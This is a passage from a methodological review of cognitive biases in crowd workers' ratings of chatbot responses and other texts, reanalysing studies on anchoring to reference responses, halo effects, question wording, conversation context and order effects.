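This doesn't show that working slowly makes people more prone to anchoring, because the researchers randomly assigned the reference but not the workers' speed. The reference also made the task longer, so a worker who was "slower than average" with it might have been faster than average without it. The slower workers in the two conditions may therefore have been different kinds of people.

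The seven slower workers who averaged 39.65 account for most of the 14-point difference on the combined screen. They may have had a low opinion of the responses, but they may also have used a different unit. With no reference and no fixed scale, a worker could reasonably mark out of 10, and a few workers doing so would be enough to lower the average a lot. In an invented example, if three of the seven marked out of 10 and averaged 6, while the other four marked out of 100 and averaged 65, the group's average would be 39.7. Santhanam and colleagues released their anonymised data, so checking the individual workers' ratings could settle the question.

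The finding on experience depends on even fewer people. On the combined screen, workers who had evaluated chatbot conversations before averaged 38.36 without the reference and 74.41 with it, a difference of 36 points, but one group had only five such workers and the other had four. The remaining workers averaged 66.8 without the reference and 72.6 with it, as calculated from the overall averages.

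Santhanam and colleagues reported the opposite pattern on separate screens, with a stronger effect among inexperienced workers. Those workers averaged 63.74 without the reference and 71.45 with it. The overall averages imply that experienced workers averaged 57.3 without it and 63.8 with it. The difference is therefore almost the same for both groups, at 7.7 points for inexperienced workers and 6.4 for experienced workers.

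Because workers varied so much, the overall effect is also less certain than the reported p < 0.001 suggests. The gap between faster and slower workers on the combined screen without a reference implies that the workers' averages there had a standard deviation of at least 16 points. If the other groups varied as much, the 14-point difference would be about 2.8 standard errors, which would still be fairly good evidence of an effect. But the 7.8-point difference on separate screens would be only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two effects would be less than one standard error, so the experiment gives little reason to think that separate screens reduce anchoring.

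### Why the reference raised consistency

The reference raised the ICC in three of the four comparisons, most for coherence on separate screens, where it rose from 0.151 to 0.727. The ICC for readability on separate screens fell from 0.874 to 0.835.

Santhanam and colleagues do not state whether these ICCs describe a single worker's ratings or the average of the whole group's, but their results show that they describe the average. The reported ICC for seven experienced workers' coherence ratings is −0.88. When *k* workers rate the same items, the ICC for the consistency of a single worker's ratings can't fall below −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.17 for seven workers.

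Readability had an ICC of 0.921 among the 22 workers who saw the reference on the combined screen. When the researchers split these workers into two groups of 11, the ICCs were 0.86 and 0.83, close to the 0.85 that the formula for averages predicts for 11 workers.

The same formula, run backwards, gives the consistency of one worker:

*r* = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)·*R*)

Here *R* is the reported ICC and *k* is the number of workers. The table shows the results for the four groups.

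| Screens | Quality | One worker, no reference | One worker, reference of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | Readability | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Both together | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| One per screen | Readability | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| One per screen | Coherence | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Even with the reference, differences between the responses account for less than half of the variation in individual ratings. The groups were similar in size, so the number of workers explains little of the change in ICCs between conditions. For example, adding four workers to the combined-screen group without a reference would have raised its readability ICC only from 0.74 to about 0.78, well short of 0.921.

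Santhanam and colleagues interpreted the higher consistency as a sign of anchoring, but a uniform pull towards 100 would leave the ICC unchanged. If all ratings move halfway to 100, the differences between responses, the differences between workers and the random errors all halve. Each variance falls to a quarter, so the ratios between them stay the same. The researchers analysed the logarithms of the ratings, and the same argument applies if the pull is uniform on that scale. For the ICC to rise, the reference must reduce the differences in workers' leniency or the random errors proportionally more than it reduces the differences between responses.

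A shared unit would reduce differences in leniency between workers. If a worker uses numbers twice as large as everyone else's, their ratings are all higher by the same amount on a log scale, which is a form of leniency. Reducing these differences would raise the 2020 figures if they measure absolute agreement, but not if they measure consistency. The paper doesn't specify which.

The human reply could also have given the workers a clearer idea of what to judge. This is a plausible explanation for the coherence ratings on separate screens, where the ICC without a reference was close to zero. The −0.88 comes from this group, while its 11 inexperienced workers had an ICC of 0.46. Random answers would usually give an ICC near zero, so a strongly negative one suggests that some workers rated responses highly when others rated them poorly, perhaps because they had misunderstood the question or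 thought a low number was good. Such a mistake is harder to make when the screen shows a human reply with a score of 100. If so, the reference would have made the ratings more accurate as well as more consistent.

Santhanam and colleagues also reported that readability ratings were more consistent than coherence ratings. That holds for three of the four groups. In the fourth, which used the combined screen without a reference, coherence ratings were slightly more consistent, at 0.76 against 0.74.

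### Experienced and inexperienced workers

Both of the original experiments found more consistent ratings among workers with no experience of similar studies, and Braggaar and colleagues reported the same. Each of these comparisons used groups of very different sizes. In the 2020 experiment, four experienced workers who saw the reference on the combined screen had an ICC of 0.61 for readability, and 18 inexperienced workers had 0.91. These figures imply single-worker ICCs of 0.28 and 0.36, a much smaller gap. For coherence, the group ICCs of 0.52 and 0.84 imply single-worker ICCs of 0.21 and 0.23.

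Without a reference on the combined screen, the single-worker figure for readability was 0.14 for both groups of workers. For coherence, experienced workers did better, at 0.33 against 0.11. On separate screens, the results were mixed. Experienced workers were more consistent on readability without a reference, but with one, their ratings were unrelated to one another, with an ICC of −0.2 for a group of six.

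In the replication, between 5 and 10 people in each format had experience and at least 32 did not. Converting all eight pairs of ICCs to single-worker consistency gives an average of 0.20 for experienced workers and 0.18 for inexperienced ones. The replication therefore reproduced the difference in the published ICCs but gives no reason to exclude experienced workers. In the original 2019 experiment, part of the gap remains after the conversion. With the fixed reference, single-worker consistency for readability was 0.08 for seven experienced workers and 0.37 for 33 inexperienced ones.

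The finding that faster workers are more consistent holds up a little better. In the replication, they were still more consistent in seven of eight comparisons after the same conversion, though usually only slightly. They aren't necessarily better judges, since people in a hurry may share a shortcut such as favouring long responses.

Santhanam and colleagues recommended magnitude estimation for future evaluations of chatbots, partly because of its consistency and partly because workers preferred it. The preference was slight, with 42 of the 77 workers choosing magnitude estimation and 35 choosing the Likert scale. The replication found that magnitude estimation was no more consistent than the Likert scale.

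### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Changing the reference's value would help separate anchoring from a change of unit. The worker in the earlier example would give the human reply 80 out of 100 and a chatbot's response 60. If the reference only sets the unit, the response gets three-quarters of the reference's value. If the worker keeps marking out of 100, but the reference pulls the rating 30% of the way towards its own value, the response gets a similar rating when the reference is 100 (72 rather than 75) but a much higher one when the reference is 50 (57 rather than 37.5).

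| Value of the reference | Rating if it only sets the unit | Rating if it only acts as an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5 | 57 |
| 100 | 75 | 72 |
| 200 | 150 | 102 |

The two explanations predict nearly the same rating when the reference score is 100 but very different ratings when it is 50 or 200, so an experiment that uses only 100 can't distinguish them.

Real workers would probably do some of both. S. S. Stevens, who developed magnitude estimation in the 1950s for judgements such as loudness, noticed that the number assigned to the reference could change the shape of the resulting scale, so ratings are unlikely to be exactly proportional to the reference's value. Researchers could test this by plotting the logarithm of the rating against the logarithm of the reference's value. A slope of 1 would mean that workers used the reference purely as a unit, and a slope of 0 would mean that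 they ignored its value.

The computed-reference group from 2019 offers a rough first check, because its reference values varied while the responses were nearly the same as in the fixed-reference group. But the values came from formulas applied to the conversations, so they may be related to how good the responses were. Some values may also have looked absurd to workers, such as a very low score for a perfectly clear human reply.

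This experiment would miss one kind of anchoring. A worker might use the reference as a unit but still give 65% of its value to a response that seems half as good. The ratings would still double when the reference's value doubled. To detect this, researchers could ask workers to rate one chatbot's response with another chatbot's response as the reference. If response A gets 80 and response B gets 40 against the human reply, A should get 200 when B is the reference with a score of 100. A lower rating would suggest that workers keep their ratings too close to the reference's score.

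Separating the number's effect on ratings from the text's effect requires more groups. In a demonstration of magnitude estimation for language, WebExp, a tool for running experiments online, has people choose a number for the first item and rate later items in proportion to it. A group that did this with the human reply would see the text but would not be given a number. Its ratings could be compared with those from a group given a reference of 100 by dividing each rating by the number for the human reply. If the results matched, the researchers' number would have had no effect beyond setting the unit.

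It would also help to have the group without a reference rate the human reply, unlabelled, along with the other responses. If it averaged about 81, a change of unit alone could explain the difference on the combined screen in the 2020 experiment. If it averaged 95, a change of unit would raise the chatbot responses' average only to 62, and most of the difference would need another explanation.

Another way to measure the effect of the reference text is to show it after raters have given a first score. In *AbGen* (2025), experts rated language models' research plans from 1 to 5 before seeing the human-written reference, and could then adjust their scores if they had overlooked something. This order was meant to keep them from marking down reasonable plans just for being different from the reference. If crowd workers rated chatbot responses this way, comparing their scores before and after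 would show how much the human reply changed their opinions, although they may be reluctant to change a score they have already given.

Any of these experiments would need larger groups than those in the 2020 study, which had 18 to 22 workers each. If workers' averages have a standard deviation of 16 points, an experiment needs about 63 workers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference.

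### Whether the results apply to current chatbots

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2020 experiment with human raters and current chatbots. The closest recent work, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), studies how earlier scores affect model judges.

A reference could well affect ratings differently today. The human reply was a high standard for the chatbots of 2019, so almost any pull towards 100 would have raised their ratings. A current chatbot's response may be clearer and more relevant than a quick reply on Reddit. If it deserves 120, a pull towards 100 lowers its rating. The reference would then raise the ratings of weak chatbots and lower those of strong ones, making the gap between them look smaller than it is.

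Consistency figures may not apply to current chatbots either, because these rarely write the broken or irrelevant sentences that made some of the older responses easy to mark down. If the responses in a set are all fairly good, their quality varies less, and the ICC falls even if workers judge as carefully as before.

It is also hard to tell how many current evaluations a reference could have affected. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers report human evaluations of long texts, including dialogue, at computational linguistics conferences. They reviewed 284 papers by hand and used a language model to analyse more than 1,800 others, in whole or in part. Only about half of the papers included the rating guidelines, so readers of the rest may be unable to tell whether raters saw a reference response or what score it had.

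## Experiments that change the questions, wording and context

Besides deciding whether to show a reference, a developer has to choose how many questions to put on each screen, how to word them and how much of the conversation workers see. Researchers have varied each of these choices, but seldom with responses from current chatbots. The workers in their experiments mostly judged short computer-generated texts, film recommendations written by people, or documents from search engines.

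### Questions asked together or apart

*RankME* tested whether rating each quality in a separate task would prevent halo effects. Three workers rated each of 300 short texts, 100 from each of three systems, for naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written the text), informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the data) and overall quality. Workers rated all three qualities in a single task in one version of the experiment and in separate tasks in the other.

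The experiment also compared three rating formats: a 6-point Likert scale, ordinary magnitude estimation, and magnitude estimation in which workers rated the systems' texts relative to one another. In the table, the first figure is for qualities rated together and the second is for qualities rated separately.

| Measure | Likert scale | Magnitude estimation | Magnitude estimation with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
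| Correlation, naturalness and overall quality | 0.54 / −0.01 | 0.44 / −0.03 | 0.28 / −0.04 |
| Correlation, informativeness and overall quality | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| Correlation, naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 / −0.18 | 0.03 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.08 |
| ICC, naturalness | 0.07 / 0.12 | −0.03 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.42 |
| ICC, overall quality | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.68 |
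| ICC, informativeness | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.82 |

Collecting the ratings in separate tasks cut the correlation between naturalness and overall quality from 0.54 to −0.01 on the Likert scale. Agreement between workers rose in eight of the nine comparisons, all except informativeness on the Likert scale.

The ICCs suggest that most of the 0.54 correlation came from errors shared by the ratings of naturalness and overall quality. For example, a worker might have formed a general impression of a text and given it similar scores for both. Workers who rated everything together on the Likert scale barely agreed on which texts were more natural (an ICC of 0.07) or better overall (0.02). If the errors in the two ratings were independent, ratings this unreliable could have a correlation of at most √(0.07 × 0.02), or about 0.04.

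That fits a halo effect, but the experiment also changed other things. Workers who rated naturalness separately no longer saw the input data, so they couldn't mark a text down for leaving something out. With separate tasks, the two ratings of a text could also come from different workers, who don't share errors even if each is prone to halo effects. Hiding the input can't explain everything, though, because workers who rated overall quality saw it in both versions and their ICC still rose from 0.02 to 0.41.

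Separate tasks also did not produce three independent measurements. The correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose to 0.54 on the Likert scale. That is close to the maximum of 0.57 that the same formula gives for ratings with ICCs of 0.78 and 0.41. For the other two formats, the maximums are 0.69 and 0.75, and the correlations were 0.71 and 0.74. If the ICCs and the correlations describe the same ratings, workers who rated "overall quality" on its own were in effect rating informativeness, and a developer who asks both questions pays for the same information twice.

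Asking one question at a time doesn't always improve agreement. In the 2020 experiment by Santhanam and colleagues, workers without a reference agreed far less about coherence when the question about it had its own screen.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) ran a larger comparison with 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles that other crowd workers had written. They collected 74 to 100 ratings per text on each of five criteria, such as coherence and readability, both one criterion at a time and all five together. They concluded that rating the criteria together biased the average and spread of the ratings. But they had no independent measure of quality and treated the separate ratings as unbiased.

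Workers also earned two cents for one rating in a separate task but five cents for five ratings in a joint task, so they had less reason to think hard about each joint rating. Many people worked on both versions, 137 for the reviews and 262 for the profiles, and may have remembered the texts.

Even where a halo effect exists, it may not be the main problem. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings of summaries. Ratings of different qualities had an average correlation of 0.543 among crowd workers and 0.438 among experts, which suggests a mild halo. But the correlation between the two groups' overall scores was only 0.068. If the halo were the main problem, crowd workers would have confused one quality with another but still matched the experts on overall quality.

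The crowd workers were consistent with one another, but they judged something different from what the experts did. One worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, as high as the experts' agreement with one another on relevance. The workers didn't simply favour long summaries, since the correlations between their ratings and length were below 0.1.

### Wording of questions and descriptions

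Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, argue that the wording of a question can also bias ratings. Their example is "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which suggests that A is more fluent. A neutral version would ask how the two compare. They also warn that instructions can reveal which system the researchers built. If a team's system ends every sentence with a full stop, and the instructions describe full stops as more formal than exclamation marks, workers can guess which answer the team hopes for. Example responses in the instructions may have a similar effect if they resemble one system's output.

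These examples are hypothetical, since Schoch and colleagues wrote an opinion paper and did not test any wording on raters. They cite a 2012 study by Dell and colleagues as evidence that people try to please researchers. Participants in that study tended to prefer whichever system they knew the interviewer had developed, even if it was worse. Schoch and colleagues' own data come from a survey of 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Only 8 of the 51 papers with a human evaluation gave the wording of the questions, so readers usually can't check for leading questions. The survey did not measure how common such questions are or how far they shift ratings.

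A developer could test the effect of the wording directly and cheaply by asking half of the workers how much more fluent A is than B, and the other half how much more fluent B is than A. The difference between the two groups' average preferences for A would measure that effect.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) includes a small experiment that reworded the text people rated but kept the question the same. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100, and the prompts in each pair had the same meaning. The average rating differed significantly within one pair (p = 0.025) but not within the other. Two participants (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart to prompts with the same meaning. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so some of that gap could be noise.

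There is better evidence on the effect of how developers describe the chatbot. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 workers through Prolific to use one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each worker first read a page about the model's abilities. The page described the right model for a third of the workers, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest. The workers then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

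Before they started, workers who expected a better model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't disappear. The quality of the workers' output, as scored by GPT-5, depended on which model they had used, not on how it had been described.

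The remaining gap probably understates the effect of the description. The best model could not be described as a better one, so the workers with inflated expectations used weaker models on average, but they still had a higher opinion of their models than the other workers had of theirs.

Morabito and colleagues also found that workers' opinions of the model improved if it had met their expectations (standardised coefficient about 0.5), while success at the tasks made almost no difference. The result about expectations is less informative than it looks, because "it did better than I expected" and "I now think more highly of it" mean nearly the same thing.

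They extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, but their participants read a description of one chatbot and then rated it as a whole. Workers who compare two unlabelled responses have no such description. The finding applies more directly to evaluations in which workers chat with a model whose name or reputation they know.

### How much of the conversation workers see

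Reading a whole conversation to judge one response takes time, so developers often show workers only the last exchange. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how this affects workers' judgements. They took 40 conversations from a collection in which one person asks for a film and another recommends one. People wrote the "system" responses, so the study is about judging conversations, not about any particular chatbot.

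Mechanical Turk workers saw the response with zero, three or seven earlier messages from the conversation. The researchers treated seven messages as the full context. Three workers judged whether each response was relevant to the user's request, and three rated its usefulness on a three-point scale. The workers who rated usefulness also saw the user's next reply.

Without context, workers called more responses relevant. To measure agreement, Siro and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree:

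kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Earlier conversation shown | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Workers agreed more about relevance as they saw more of the conversation, but they agreed most about usefulness when they saw three messages. Siro and colleagues suggest that the full conversation sometimes contradicts the user's next reply. For instance, a user who said earlier that they had seen a film may promise to watch it when the system recommends it again. Workers can reasonably disagree about whether that recommendation was useful.

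These differences are uncertain, because a kappa from 40 conversations has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The fall from 0.68 to 0.56 could easily be due to chance, and even the rise from 0.53 to 0.70 is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference.

The rise in kappa for relevance could also be a by-product of the lenient ratings. Suppose two workers give the same answer for 85% of the responses. If each calls half of the responses relevant, they agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.70. If each calls 80% relevant, chance agreement is 68%, and kappa is 0.53. So workers without context might have agreed as often as the others but had a lower kappa because they said "relevant" more often.

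Comparing labels across conditions gives clearer evidence that context matters. Workers in the same condition agreed fairly well with each other, but labels often differed between conditions. Only 61% of relevance labels were the same with no context as with full context, and random answers to a yes-or-no question would match about half the time. Only 15% of usefulness labels were the same. Random choices among three labels would match about a third of the time, so context must have moved many usefulness labels in a consistent direction.

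### Lenience without evidence

Siro and colleagues call the higher relevance ratings a positivity bias. They explain that workers who can't see the earlier conversation have no grounds for marking a response down. This may be a sensible default rather than a cognitive bias. Suppose that 70% of the recommendations in these conversations suit the user. A worker who sees only the last exchange, finds nothing wrong with it and has to answer yes or no is more likely to be right if they answer yes. If every worker does this, they will label every response relevant, although only 70% are.

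A bias would be more plausible if workers stayed too generous when they could express doubt. Researchers could ask them for the probability that a response is relevant, then compare their average answer with the share of responses that workers who see the full conversation rate as relevant. In the example, an answer of 70% would be well calibrated and 90% would be too lenient. Offering a "can't tell" option would be a simpler check.

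The labels are too favourable whether workers are biased or lack evidence, and adding more workers won't correct them. They are most favourable to chatbots whose faults show only in context. For example, a chatbot that recommends a film the user has already rejected looks as good as one that takes the rejection into account. Warning workers against generosity might help if they are biased, but if they lack evidence, they need to see more of the conversation.

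Workers may not need the full conversation. Siro and colleagues also gave workers who had no context either the user's first message asking for a film or stating a preference, or a summary by GPT-4, a 2023 model. With the first message, agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the full conversation. With the summaries it was 0.60 and 0.63, and some workers said the summaries lost the user's emotion. The first message probably works well because users in this collection tend to state one preference early and keep to it. It would be a poor guide to a conversation that changes subject. The study had no ratings from the original users, so it can't show which amount of context led to the most accurate labels.

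### The user's next reply

A user's reply to a response may be as informative as what came before the response. The same three researchers studied this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024), using 100 responses from the same film conversations and 84 Mechanical Turk workers. They randomly assigned workers to see either the user's request and the response alone, or those plus the user's next reply. Three workers rated each response for each quality on a slider from 0 to 100.

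| Quality | Median without / with reply | ICC without / with reply | Correlation with experts' satisfaction ratings, without / with reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 / 65 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70 / 56 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37 / 50 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25 / 22 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.42 |

Showing workers the user's reply changed their usefulness ratings most. Without it, they rated usefulness much as they rated relevance. They gave lower usefulness scores when they could see from the reply that the user had already watched a film or disliked its lead actor. Their usefulness ratings also agreed more closely with two experts' ratings of user satisfaction, although with 100 responses the increase in agreement from 0.55 to 0.66 could be due to chance.

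The user's reply is evidence of usefulness, and the instructions told workers to use it when rating usefulness. Relevance depends on whether the response fits what the user had asked for. Yet some workers gave high relevance scores to recommendations that didn't fit the request if the user accepted them, and low scores to recommendations that did fit if the user disliked them. A developer who wants both ratings could show the reply only when asking about usefulness.

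The ICC fell for three of the four qualities when workers saw the reply, but Siro and colleagues report that the reply improved agreement when the user's request was vague or complicated. They base this on the roughly 50 responses with the most disagreement, of which between 18 and 25 moved to the half with less disagreement when workers saw the reply. About 25 would move by chance if disagreement in the two conditions were unrelated, so the counts don't show a general improvement. The researchers also describe individual cases in which the reply clarified an ambiguous request, and these are plausible.

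### Biases created on purpose

The user's reply is another person's opinion, and workers may give such opinions too much weight. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, tested this and three other biases by building each into a task. Workers judged whether web pages, news articles and medical papers were relevant to a search topic. Unlike chatbot responses, these documents already had expert labels, so he could measure accuracy as well as agreement. In the ordinary version of the task, workers matched the experts about 80% of the time.

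In the anchoring version, workers first judged a document's relevance from its age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index", details that were almost useless for the task. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. Their first answers were right 49% of the time, as expected from guessing, and their final answers 67% of the time. Workers who saw all the information at once were right 81% of the time. The drop from 81% to 67% is about what would be expected if 44% of the first answers had stayed the same regardless of the document's content.

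The workers stuck to their own earlier answers, which differs somewhat from the anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where people's estimates moved towards the number on the wheel. Some workers may also have kept their answers to save effort. Even so, the same thing could happen in any task that collects a first score and then invites workers to revise it after seeing something new, such as a reference response.

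Eickhoff showed workers invented votes from ten earlier workers to create a bandwagon effect, in which people follow a group. Workers called a document relevant more often when more of the invented votes were for "relevant", regardless of the expert label. Showing workers the real votes of earlier workers lowered accuracy from 80% to 76%, because people copied early mistakes.

Following the majority can be sensible. If three people are each right 80% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But each worker who follows the others adds little new information, so a panel of ten may contain only two or three independent opinions. Averaging their ratings then removes much less error than averaging ten independent ones would. A developer who shows workers the average score so far would run the same risk.

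The decoy effect makes an option more attractive when a similar but worse option appears beside it. In one experiment, workers ranked three documents, of which only document A was relevant. They put the irrelevant document B first 12% of the time when the third document was unlike B, and 35% of the time when it was a similar but worse version of B. This could matter when workers rank several chatbots' responses, especially if two of the chatbots are versions of the same model, because the worse version's presence might raise the better version's ranking.

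In the fourth version, Eickhoff added the three uninformative fields to the ordinary task. When the fields showed values, workers called 59% of the documents relevant, almost the same as without the fields. When the values read "unknown", the share fell to 44%. In the film conversations, by contrast, missing information made workers more generous. This may be because nothing on those screens showed that information was missing, whereas the word "unknown" drew attention to it. A blank field in a chatbot evaluation, such as an unavailable source or user profile, could lower ratings in the same way.

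Eickhoff then repeated all the versions with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents. He also used the labels to rank search systems that had taken part in earlier competitions, and compared each ranking with the one based on experts' labels.

| Version of the task | Accuracy of labels | Correlation with experts' ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Two steps (anchoring) | 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
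| True votes shown (bandwagon) | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Similar third document (decoy) | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Some fields unknown | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.87 |

A majority vote over the labels from the four biased versions had an accuracy of 0.69, no better than most of the versions alone. The errors evidently didn't cancel out, even though they came from different kinds of task.

The rankings matter most to a developer who wants to know which system is better. None of the four versions was designed to favour a particular search system, but rankings based on the labels were still less accurate. Eickhoff made the biases strong on purpose, and few developers would ask workers to judge a response before reading it, so the anchoring figures are probably close to a worst case. Visible votes and similar options are more likely to appear in a real task.

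Systems trained on the labels also performed worse. On the news articles, one ranking program scored 0.32 on a standard measure of search quality after training on ordinary crowd labels, but 0.21 after training on the biased labels from the two-step task. A standard formula that needed no training scored 0.25, higher than the program trained on the biased labels.

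## Effects of the order and time in which items are rated

Eickhoff deliberately built biases into his tasks, but the order and time of day in which workers rate items can affect ratings in any task, so researchers can look for these effects in ratings that already exist. They have mostly studied ratings of translations, search results and tweets, and there is much less evidence from ratings of chatbot responses.

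### Regression on the previous score

Mathur and colleagues looked for order effects with a regression on the worker's previous score. In their notation, it is

Y(i, t) = β0 + β1 · Y(i, t−1) + β2 · Gold + η

Y(i, t) is worker *i*'s score for item *t* in the sequence, Gold is a measure of the item's quality, and η is noise. A positive β1 suggests assimilation, and a negative one suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy. β2 should be positive because better items should get higher scores. β0 only sets the general level of the scores, so its sign has no special meaning.

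For example, for good workers who rated translations, β1 was 0.03 and β2 was 0.74, with scores measured in standard deviations from each worker's own average. Suppose β0 is zero and a translation has a quality of 0.5. If the worker gave the previous translation a score of 1, the model predicts a score of 0.03 × 1 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.40. If the previous score was −1, it predicts 0.34. The difference of 0.06 is 1.2 points for a worker whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

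Workers whose ratings the researchers had rejected as careless had a β1 of 0.19 and a β2 of 0.26. The same change in the previous score would shift their next score by nearly 8 points.

### Contrast in yes/no tasks, assimilation in translation ratings

Mathur and colleagues applied the model to several sets of crowd workers' judgements, none of which involved chatbots. In one yes/no task, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second they decided which of two events came first. After the researchers removed workers who gave one label throughout, β1 was −0.19 in the first task and −0.51 in the second, on a log-odds scale. A worker who would answer "true" half the time after a "false" would do so about 45% of the time after a "true" in the first task, and 37% in the second.

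With all the workers included, β1 was −0.10 and +0.20, neither statistically significant. A worker who gives every item the same label always matches their previous answer, which can hide contrast among the other workers. The negative values could also come from the gambler's fallacy.

The translation ratings showed assimilation. At least 15 workers rated each of 12 sets of 100 sentences, using a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much of the meaning each translation preserved. Among good workers, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because these workers had settled on a way of using the scale. Among rejected workers, it was 0.18 in the first third and 0.23 in the last.

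In another task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. Good workers showed no significant effect, though there were too few data to rule out a small one. Workers gave six other ratings before rating the same emotion again, which may have weakened the influence of the previous score. If so, assimilation may be weaker in chatbot evaluations that ask several questions about each response.

### How large the effect on translations was

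Translations that followed a high-scored one were rated, on average, 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scored one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues thought a gap of 0.18 could change a ranking of translation systems.

The regression suggests a smaller effect. If scores are normally distributed, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a β1 of 0.03 gives a gap of only 2.2 × 0.03, or about 0.07. One reason for the mismatch may be that the larger figure, as the researchers describe it, does not adjust for the quality of the translation being scored. If good translations happened to follow other good ones, there would be a gap even without bias. Adding workers would not remove this gap, since they would all see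 the translations in the same order.

But the estimated gap of 0.07 may be too low. The researchers measured a translation's quality by its average score from workers who had seen the items in the same order. If the previous item raised everyone's score for a translation, it also raised that average, so adjusting for the average removed part of the bias from β1. If differences between translations account for half of the variation in single scores, the true β1 would be about twice the estimate, and the gap would be about 0.13.

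The effect matters less for comparing systems than for judging single items. In these data, each system's translations followed good and bad ones at random, so with enough items the systems' averages should be fair, but the scores of individual translations remain biased. A chatbot developer who trains on workers' ratings of individual responses would therefore be using biased scores, even if the chatbots' average scores were accurate.

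### Experiments that control the order

Workers' previous scores are not randomly assigned, so a positive β1 does not prove that one item affects the rating of the next. For example, if a worker rates generously for ten minutes, β1 will be positive even without such an effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the order of the items themselves.

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed workers circles one at a time and asked them to place each in one of ten bands according to its size relative to the whole set. Workers couldn't go back and change an answer. In one experiment, 50 workers saw the smallest of five circles, then the three largest, then the second smallest. Forty of them rated the smallest circle as larger than the second smallest, probably because the three large circles made the last one look small. When the first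 and last circles swapped places, only one of 50 workers made this mistake. Poor memory doesn't fully explain the result, since 16 of the 40 correctly recalled afterwards which of the two circles was larger.

In a second experiment, workers rated five large circles after first seeing either five small circles or the same large ones. The average score was 8.99 out of 10 in the first group and 6.78 in the second. This difference is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the two groups had different sets to compare the circles with. The correct average for the large circles was 8 in the set with small circles and about 5.5 in the set with only large ones, so workers who rated perfectly would have shown an even bigger difference. The second group's average for the same five circles fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second time, which is a clearer sign of an order effect.

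A chatbot response may get a lower score because the other responses in its batch are better. That is correct if the instructions tell workers to rate responses relative to the batch, but it is a contrast effect if workers are supposed to use a fixed standard. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported such an effect, tending to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

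Early items can also shape a person's opinion of the system that produced them. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested this with 359 people and an invented image model. All participants saw the same 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that was supposed to surround a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move each box. The model's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

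The order barely affected how well people placed the boxes. On average, their boxes covered 75% or 76% of the correct area in every group. The only clear effect was when the model was wrong about a difficult photograph. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. Seeing errors early seems to have made people slightly less willing to trust the model.

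In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and were told that the model had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, but the second session was identical for everyone. Agreement with the model in that session was almost the same in the three groups, at 63%, 62% and 61%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update.

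A crowd worker who meets the same chatbot many times might carry over an early impression in the same way. The experiments suggest that the effect would be small, but they involved locating faces in photographs, a task with a correct answer. Workers can be swayed more easily when they judge whether a response is interesting or helpful. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how the design of a labelling task changes the labels, cites survey research in which opinion questions were more sensitive to wording and order than factual questions.

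### Changes over a long batch

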